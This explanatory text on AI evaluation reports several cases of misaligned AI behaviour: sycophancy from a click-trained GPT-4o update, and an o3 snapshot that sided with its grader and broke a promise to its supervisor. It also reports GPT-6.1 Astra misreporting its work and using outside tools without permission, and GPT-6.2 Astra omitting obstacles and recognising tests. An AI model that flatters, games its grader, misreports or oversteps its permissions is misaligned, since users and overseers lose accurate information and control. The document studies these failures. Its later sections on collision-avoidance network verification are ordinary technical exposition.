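The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A request for an opinion on a business plan fits neither category. OpenAI also tested for made-up facts and deception, but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

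In the *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences between responses and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it. However, the new reward signal had trained the model to earn thumbs clicks, so the test gave a flattering model an unfair advantage, even though it looks like the best evidence of all because it used real people using the product as they normally would. The wrong model had a similar advantage when the faulty sensor also supplied the test labels.

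Clicks also reflect how people feel at the time. Someone told that their plan is brilliant may be pleased at first and find out months later that it was not. In its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The remaining evidence came from experts who talk to each new model before launch, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These testers know the Model Spec well and are supposed to notice what automated tests miss. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name flattery as the problem. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

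OpenAI had foreseen the risk of flattery. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, people at the company had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that a release had to pass. The update would probably have failed a check against the Model Spec.

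Such a check doesn't need many prompts. Suppose the old model praised bad plans 10% of the time and the new one 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 50 prompts per model give a margin of about 19 percentage points either way, which is just enough to keep the two ranges from overlapping. Deciding to test for undue praise and writing down what counts as undue are harder than running the test.

OpenAI had good numbers but a few uneasy testers, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. Lambert finds the choice understandable. By his estimate, the company had hundreds of measurements, and AI researchers spend their careers improving measured scores. Models that feel strange are also common, and testers can find it very hard to work out what is off. If a company held back every model that made someone uneasy, it would hold back some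 good ones.

That is a fair reason not to treat the testers' impression as a veto, but a weaker reason to launch without finding out what had caused it, when the company could have waited a few days. OpenAI has since added flattery tests to its release process. It also committed to letting behavioural problems, including deception and personality, block a launch on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B results are good.

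### Tracing the goblins

The second habit was less harmful and took much longer to explain. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company investigated the model's verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to check those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" rose 52%.

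This did not seem alarming, and a single goblin in an answer could be charming. The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated in responses that used the "Nerdy" personality. This was one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, and its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

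A playful prompt alone could produce that difference, but goblins had become more common from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected that training was amplifying them. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Keeping the task the same matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a request for a tax calculation, and may also earn different rewards.

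The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If creatures had no effect on the scores, we would expect a figure closer to 50%.

The percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, since an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful in other ways too. One could test the wording separately by replacing "goblin" with "small problem" in a finished answer and scoring it again. The distinction matters less for explaining the habit, because if goblins tend to appear in answers that score well, training will produce more goblins, whichever part of the answer raised the score.

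### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared in answers to people who had never chosen that personality. The investigators tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Something like this can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Take a very small model of the habit, in which the log-odds of a goblin (the logarithm of the probability that one appears divided by the probability that none does) are

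$$a + bn$$

where $n$ is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. The parameter $a$ affects every answer, and $b$ affects only Nerdy ones. Suppose training rewards goblins under the Nerdy prompt and nowhere else. With $n = 1$, a change in $a$ has exactly the same effect as a change in $b$, so gradient steps raise both by the same amount. If the log-odds for Nerdy answers go up by 2, then $a$ has gone up by 1 and $b$ by 1. For a rare word, this multiplies its frequency by about 7.4 in Nerdy answers and by about 2.7 in all the others.

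OpenAI saw nearly the same proportional rise in both settings. In this small model, that would mean nearly all of the change had gone into $a$. A real network has no single parameter for goblins, but the example shows that what a model learns from a reward given in only one setting can affect its behavior in others.

Reused training data then made the habit harder to remove. Developers often take responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those responses mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins more often, and some of its new responses can enter the next round of data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

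OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to an instruction in the Codex prompt to keep the creatures out of its responses.

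The evidence for transfer from the Nerdy reward is good but circumstantial. The most direct test would have been a second training run without that reward, and OpenAI does not describe one. But it is hard to think of another explanation that accounts for all of the concentration in Nerdy answers, the audit scores and the parallel rise.

### Were these just badly chosen rewards?

The flattery seems to have happened mostly because OpenAI rewarded the wrong things. Giving clicks too much influence over the score trains the model to give answers that get clicks, and the fix is to change the signals or their weights.

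The goblins fit this explanation less well. The Nerdy reward was flawed, and without it the habit might never have taken hold, but nobody had rewarded goblins in ordinary conversations. A reviewer who checked only the rewards for those conversations could have approved them all and still ended up with goblins. To catch the problem in advance, the reviewer would have had to predict how far a habit learned from 2.5% of responses would spread, which can't be determined from the reward.

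Even a correct reward can teach the wrong habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game. The flaw was in the training levels, which always placed the coin at the right-hand end, so the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

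Habits worse than a verbal tic may also spread. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model learned to cheat on its training tasks for reward, it became more likely to misbehave on other kinds of prompts.

Developers can fix the coin problem by putting the coin in different places. More generally, they can add training situations in which the wrong habit and the right one lead to different actions, so that the wrong one loses reward. But a model can also learn to work out what its *grader* (the process that scores its outputs) rewards, and then produce that. This habit can persist however many situations developers add, because it scores well in all of them.

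### Testing whether a model works for its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this habit *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model acts the same as a well-behaved one. Both are then equally likely to pass a test, so even a thousand passes don't show which one the developers have.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed its grader wanted, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that presented the grader's preferences as fact. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model could not copy its behaviour from them. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is unreliable, because a capable model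 may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

Most of the experiments used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Even with a harmless choice, changing the grader's preference alone gave muddled results. If a model learned that the grader liked double quotes, it might infer that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. So the documents always described a conflict. In one copy of the model, the grader wanted style $f$ and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies used $f$:

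$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap that it sides with the leadership.

To check the method, the team trained three models to please a known party: users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. It did less well on three other tests, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

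They then applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late snapshots. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed little. This counts against the idea that later snapshots were simply better at absorbing documents, because that should have widened every gap.

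One experiment replaced programming style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
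| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty in that condition is not very reassuring, since it seems to have depended on what the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

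The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if the method found no reward-seeking in another model, that might only mean the documents hadn't worked. Even so, the rising trend is a reason not to blame only badly chosen rewards. A better reward would have changed what these snapshots did during training, but it might have left them just as dependent on the grader.

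### When the tests did stop a release

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release it, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

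Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, gives the reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

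Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of its task and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. The trade-off resembles the problem of weighting reward signals, where a reward for persistence can also reward a model for ignoring a limit. That resemblance doesn't establish the cause, which OpenAI said it would investigate.

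The GPT-4o update had also done well on other measures, but in April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. By September 2026, poor results on those tests could block the release of a more capable model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and accepts that this slows its releases.

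A failed test of this kind is easier to interpret than a passed one. A reward-seeking model has reason to look honest when it recognises a test, so a poor score probably reflects a real problem, while a good score may only mean that the model knew what was being tested. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will build later models on the same base and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may teach a reward-seeking model what graders check for without changing its reasons for behaving well.

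OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't show whether he is right, since they would look the same if the model had only become better at spotting the tests.

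## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network: checking against an exact specification

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes too close. The task is narrow enough that people can write down the right answers, which nobody can do for everything people ask ChatGPT. The system's designers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations before anyone trained a neural network, and the network only had to reproduce that advice in less memory. Anyone can therefore look up what the network should output in each of those situations. The network is also small enough for a computer to prove things about its outputs over a whole range of situations, including ones that nobody has tested.

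### A table too large for the aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that it often raises false alarms. A new family of systems, ACAS X, should replace it. ACAS Xa, the direct successor to TCAS II, gives vertical advice. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal advice, such as turning left.

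Engineers derive the advice from a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the situation changes step by step, partly by chance and partly because of what the aircraft does. Each piece of advice $a$ in a situation $s$ gets a score:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward $r(s,a)$ is strongly negative for a collision and slightly negative for an alert that disturbs the flight. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, so the sum is the average score of what follows if the aircraft keeps taking the best advice. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter and stores the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the highest score.

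The complete tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned out the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, but it still takes up more than 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 MB of memory.

In 2016 Kyle Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with small networks trained to imitate it. Each of the 45 networks for ACAS Xu has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each network takes five inputs that describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving, and outputs a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit in about 2.3 MB.

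This case avoids many of the problems that make learned models hard to check. The table supplies the labels and is also the specification, so the two can't disagree. If the listed situations are the whole task, the table can serve as both training set and test set, because a network that memorised them all would be perfect. For the same reason, developers can train five networks and keep the best without exaggerating how good it is.

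But the table lists separate points, and real aircraft also fly between them. Checking the network there takes a different method.

### Proving a property for every input

A test runs the network on one input, while *formal verification* covers a whole set of inputs at once. For example, researchers required that the ACAS Xu network never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft, called the intruder, is close, straight ahead and flying towards the network's own aircraft. These situations include infinitely many combinations of distance, angle and speed, so a program can't try them all and instead calculates limits on the network's outputs.

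A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate the method:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

The input set is every $x$ from 0 to 2, and the property to prove is that $f(x)$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest approach, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could have:

- $x$ lies in [0, 2], so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in [0, 2].
- $x-1$ lies in [−1, 1], so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies in [0, 1].
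- $f(x)$ therefore lies between 0 − 1 and 2 − 0, which is the interval [−1, 2].

No output can fall outside these limits, so an upper limit of 1.5 or less would have been a proof. An upper limit of 2 doesn't settle whether the output can exceed 1.5. The output could reach 2 only if the first neuron output 2, which requires $x = 2$, while the second output 0, which requires $x$ to be at most 1. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as independent, even though both receive the same $x$.

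The second neuron is the difficult one because its input can be negative or positive. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call such a neuron *unstable*. It switches on at $x = 1$, so the natural step is to split the input set there:

- From 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and $f(x) = x$, which lies in [0, 1].
- From 1 to 2, both neurons are on and $f(x) = x - (x-1) = 1$.

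The outputs range over [0, 1], so the property holds. The proof works because each piece has a linear formula in which the two copies of $x$ cancel. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain interval arithmetic on the second piece subtracts [0, 1] from [1, 2] and gets [0, 2], which is still too wide.

If the property had been that $f(x)$ never exceeds 0.9, the same procedure would have found a *counterexample*, such as $x = 0.95$. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it once.

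*Branch-and-bound* alternates between bounding and splitting until every piece is settled. Its weakness is that each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces. A network with 300 neurons could in principle need $2^{300}$ pieces, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Fewer neurons are unstable when the input set is small, but each unstable neuron makes the limits looser, and the looseness compounds from layer to layer.

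Better limits reduce the need to split. Instead of an interval, a program can put a straight line under the unstable neuron. For any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ is at least $\alpha(x-1)$. The first neuron always outputs $x$ on this input set, so

$$f(x) \le x - \alpha(x-1)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the right-hand side reaches 2 at $x = 2$, as before. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it reaches exactly 1.5, which is just enough. With $\alpha = 1$ it is 1 everywhere, which is the best possible limit, so there is no need to split. Passing such lines through the layers is called *linear bound propagation*. The verification program α,β-CROWN improves these limits by following their gradient step by step, much as training does with a loss, but it keeps the network's parameters fixed.

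### From days to seconds

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first program of this kind for deep networks, in 2017. It searches for an input that breaks the property, treating each ReLU as a condition the input must satisfy and splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. If the search checks every case without finding such an input, the property holds.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" introduced ten properties for ACAS Xu and tested its solver on them. Later work checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

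The same 186 checks are now part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs that began in 2020. In 2026 programs had 116 seconds for each check, and three of them settled all 186. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

The programs proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, about a quarter of the total. A counterexample shows only that a network violates a property, and the property itself may be wrong. Looking up the table's entries near the counterexample can help show which is wrong. If the entries satisfy the property, the network is a poor approximation of the table there. If they violate it too, someone has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

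The competition has grown quickly. Eight teams submitted programs in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 programs. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 *instances*, each of which combines a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. Here are its results on some of the tasks:

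| Task | Parameters per network | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

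The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for the largest network in the table but left more than a third unsettled for transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input set, and some VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU and harder to enclose between straight lines.

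Most of the image properties are also much weaker than the ones for ACAS Xu. Each requires only that the network's classification of one picture stay the same if every pixel changes slightly. In the transformer task, each colour value may change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A proof of this covers an enormous number of nearly identical pictures, but it isn't evidence about how the network will classify a new photograph.

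The sentence classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the property covers the smallest box that contains a sentence and its rephrasings. Most points in such a box probably don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could produce.

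It is hard to prove that a classifier's labels are stable, even when researchers train it for stability. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was stable for only 66.0%. Developers of larger models mostly rely on tests, and some measure how thorough those tests are by counting how many neurons they activate.

### Checking the verifiers

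Verification programs are complicated software and have bugs of their own. VNN-COMP discourages careless answers by giving 10 points for a correct one, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. A program that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0$$

which means that $p$ must be above 15/16, or about 94%. The program NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances correctly and 86 wrongly. This added up to −3,270 points, and it scored zero for the task.

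The judges can check a reported counterexample by running the network, but they can't check a reported proof this way because the program outputs only the word "holds". If two programs disagree, the judges accept the proof unless the program reporting a violation produces a valid counterexample. A program can therefore earn full points for a false proof if no competitor finds a counterexample.

A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and none of the others reported more. No one found a counterexample, so ACT got the maximum score. ACT may have had a better method, but it gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. The designers of the transformer task had also removed most of the instances with known counterexamples, which makes the task bad at exposing false proofs.

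Other tasks are meant to catch such mistakes. In one, the designers build networks from logic puzzles whose answers they already know. In another, SoundnessBench, they train networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the main track was on SoundnessBench. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its two developers had produced it in two months by having Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write the program.

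A record like this is good evidence, but it comes from testing, and a user who relies on a proof about an aircraft might want more. In the long term, the organisers want each program to output a proof that a second, much simpler program can check line by line. An error in the complicated program would then matter much less, because the simpler one would reject the faulty proof.

### When the computer rounds

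Most of these proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers. The computer on the aircraft rounds its results, so it runs a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Anthropic's servers also ran a slightly different function from the intended one when their code mixed two levels of precision.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example in which rounding makes a true theorem false. SoftSign is a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

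$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{1+|x|}$$

In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most machine-learning software uses, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

This happens because 32-bit numbers are spaced more widely above 16 than just below it. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 should give 16.00000286, but no 32-bit number has that value, so the computer rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator then grows by more than the numerator, which makes the fraction too small.

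An error in the eighth decimal place is harmless if the network satisfies the property by a larger margin. The output of the two-neuron network above never exceeds 1, so rounding won't push it past 1.5. But when two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which one the network gives. Manino and colleagues cite work showing that rounding errors in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many existing proofs, and that an attacker can search for inputs where this happens.

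One remedy is to verify the program's actual code, including its rounding. The researchers tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 short C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance which programs were safe. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. Verifying the code directly is the right idea in principle, but these tools are far from ready to certify a network for an aircraft.

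Rounding also caused trouble for the VNN-COMP judges. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. Suppose the property is that the two-neuron network's output never exceeds 1.00005. This is true, because the highest output is 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, an output of 1 is close enough to count as a violation. One program could prove the property, another could offer $x = 1$ as a counterexample, and the judges would have to accept both.

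The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated set. The judges run the network on that input with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is valid and any program that reported a proof loses 150 points. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the program that found the counterexample gets its 10 points, but no other program loses any. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The judges' computer also rounds, so the verdict on the closest cases can still depend on the machine.

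### Storing the network's mistakes

Ten properties describe only a small part of what ACAS Xu should do. A network could satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations none of them cover. The full requirement is that the network match the table everywhere, and researchers have found a simple method, called a *Safety Net*, that guarantees this for every entry.

Once the network is trained, a program runs it on every situation in the table and compares its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differ, the program stores the correct advice in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system therefore matches the original table on every entry, however bad the network is, although a worse network requires a larger table of corrections.

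Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, publicly available systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice. HCAS uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values for the time until the aircraft are closest and five possible previous pieces of advice. Each network covers 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, or 53,792 situations. VCAS has nine networks with about four million situations each.

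| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks' advice correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a million bytes.)

At 99.65% accuracy, the network still gives the wrong advice in about 7,500 situations, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. A random sample of tests would have estimated the error rate well but missed most of the individual errors, whereas going through the whole table finds and corrects all of them.

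The networks did best with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons. Training them only on which advice is best also helped a great deal. Networks trained on all the scores typically needed at least ten times as many corrections, because they also had to fit numbers that the system never uses. The horizontal networks also struggled with angles, because −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input scale. The researchers suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead.

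Both systems are fast enough. They need less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

The researchers compare the sizes with a 4 GiB table for ACAS X. The horizontal system is about 860 times smaller than that table, and the vertical one is about 18 times smaller. Both would fit in the flight computer's 512 MB.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than ACAS X. A plain list of the best advice for all 2.15 million HCAS situations, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the Safety Net. For VCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for the Safety Net. The researchers estimate that storing the VCAS corrections more compactly would reduce the Safety Net to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list, but not by much.

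Compression would matter more for the real system. The full range of speeds and distances for ACAS Xu gives about 1.2 billion situations for each network to cover. Even for a single network, a list using one byte per situation would be more than twice as large as the flight computer's memory. The networks would also have to learn more complicated advice and would probably make more mistakes. The researchers say a Safety Net for the real system would be considerably larger than theirs, but they don't estimate its size. So they have shown that the method guarantees correct entries, but not yet that it saves enough memory for the real system.

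They also argue that an exhaustive check would meet several objectives in draft guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, though these objectives are only part of a wider assurance process.

### Between the grid points

The guarantee covers the points in the table, and a network can be right at every point and wrong in between. Take the two-neuron network again and suppose that the table lists its correct outputs at 0, 1 and 2. Now add three more neurons:

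$$g(x) = f(x) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25) - 16\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$$

The new terms cancel at 0, 1 and 2, so $g$ passes every check against the table. But $f$ gives 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, while $g$ gives 2.5.

Christensen and colleagues avoid such spikes by rounding each situation to the nearest point in the table before the network receives it, so the network never operates between points. But the system then treats different situations as the same. HCAS lists directions in steps of 9°, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5°, which is about 700 feet to one side at a distance of 9,000 feet. Table-based versions of the system blend the scores of neighbouring entries instead of rounding, so a Safety Net that matches the table at every point can still give different advice from these versions between points.

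Mathieu Damour and colleagues built the first Safety Nets in 2021, with a stronger guarantee. They divided the space of situations into 304,000 boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, they used a verification program to calculate which advice the network could give anywhere inside. If this advice wasn't consistent with the table, they stored the table's answer for the whole box. They first ran a fast program based on linear bounds, then used Reluplex and another solver for the boxes it left undecided. This check would detect a spike like the one in $g$.

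The box method takes more computation, and Damour and colleagues applied it to only one time until closest approach and one pair of speeds. It also requires someone to choose a rule for what counts as correct inside a box. If the table has "turn left" at one corner and "clear of conflict" at the next, it doesn't give the right advice for the space between them. The rule could accept either answer, for example, and the value of the proof depends on how good the rule is.

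Unlike most proofs, checking single points can account for rounding errors. The program compares the network's outputs with the table, so if it runs on the same hardware and software as the aircraft, it tests exactly the function the aircraft will use. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on their desktop processor, checking all of HCAS would take about 45 seconds and all of VCAS about half an hour. A flight computer would be slower, but engineers could still repeat the whole check on it after every software update.

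### If the table is wrong

All of this treats the table as the truth, but the table is itself the output of a program, and its scores depend on assumptions that people chose. A simple decision with invented numbers shows how much they matter. Suppose a collision scores −1 and an alert scores −0.01. Without an alert, the chance of a collision is 2%. With one, it is 0.2%. The two scores are:

- no alert: −0.02
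- alert: −0.01 − 0.002 = −0.012

The alert has the better score. If the designers had set the penalty for an alert at 0.02, its score would be −0.022 and the table would contain "clear of conflict" instead. The same would happen with the original penalty if the model's estimate of the chance of a collision without an alert were 1% when the true chance was 2%. In each case a Safety Net would reproduce the table's wrong answer perfectly, just as the earlier network faithfully learned $w = 3.29$ from a faulty sensor.

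A table can also be correct but cover the wrong range of situations. In HCAS, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds of up to 600 knots. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the HCAS speed take 50 seconds to close a gap of 20,000 feet. At 600 knots each, they take about 10. Even if a network matches every entry in the HCAS table, that isn't evidence about how it handles the faster encounter, because the table doesn't cover it.

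Finding such faults takes a requirement that doesn't come from the table. The ten ACAS Xu properties are useful here because people wrote them from their own understanding of good advice. Checking the table against them, as well as the networks, would show where the table violates them.

A more direct check is whether the aircraft stay apart. Advice that looks sensible each second can still fail over a whole encounter, for instance if it keeps switching between left and right. In 2019 Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer published proofs about complete encounters for HCAS and VCAS. They considered every position the two aircraft could reach if one of them takes the network's advice, and checked that none was a near-collision. This method doesn't use the table, so it could expose bad advice that the network had copied faithfully.

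It does need assumptions about how aircraft move and how soon they respond. Christensen and colleagues adopt a plan for HCAS and VCAS in which the pilot must first judge whether the advice is safe to follow. If pilots take longer than a proof allows for, the aircraft can reach positions the proof doesn't cover.

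## Neuron coverage: does exercising a network's insides show it was tested enough?

An image classifier has no table of right answers like the one behind ACAS Xu, and there are far too many possible images to check them all. Its developers can estimate its average error rate from a test set, but a low rate doesn't show whether the tests included the unusual situations in which the network fails. Engineers partly address this problem in ordinary programs by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's parts that the tests have exercised, and looking at what the tests missed. Since 2017 researchers have tried to do the same with the neurons in a network.

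### Coverage in ordinary software

The simplest measure, *statement coverage*, is the share of a program's statements that ran at least once during testing. Suppose a ticket program has a line that gives a discount to passengers over 65, and every passenger in the tests is 30. The discount line never runs, so the tests can't reveal a mistake in it, and the coverage report lists the line as not run. *Branch coverage* also requires every decision to come out both yes and no, so the tests need one passenger who gets the discount and one who doesn't.

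*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, is stricter, and guidance for avionics software calls for it in the most critical programs. It requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome of a decision by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a decision that is true when $c \neq 4$ and at least one of $a > 3$ and $b = 0$ holds. Four tests are enough:

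| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

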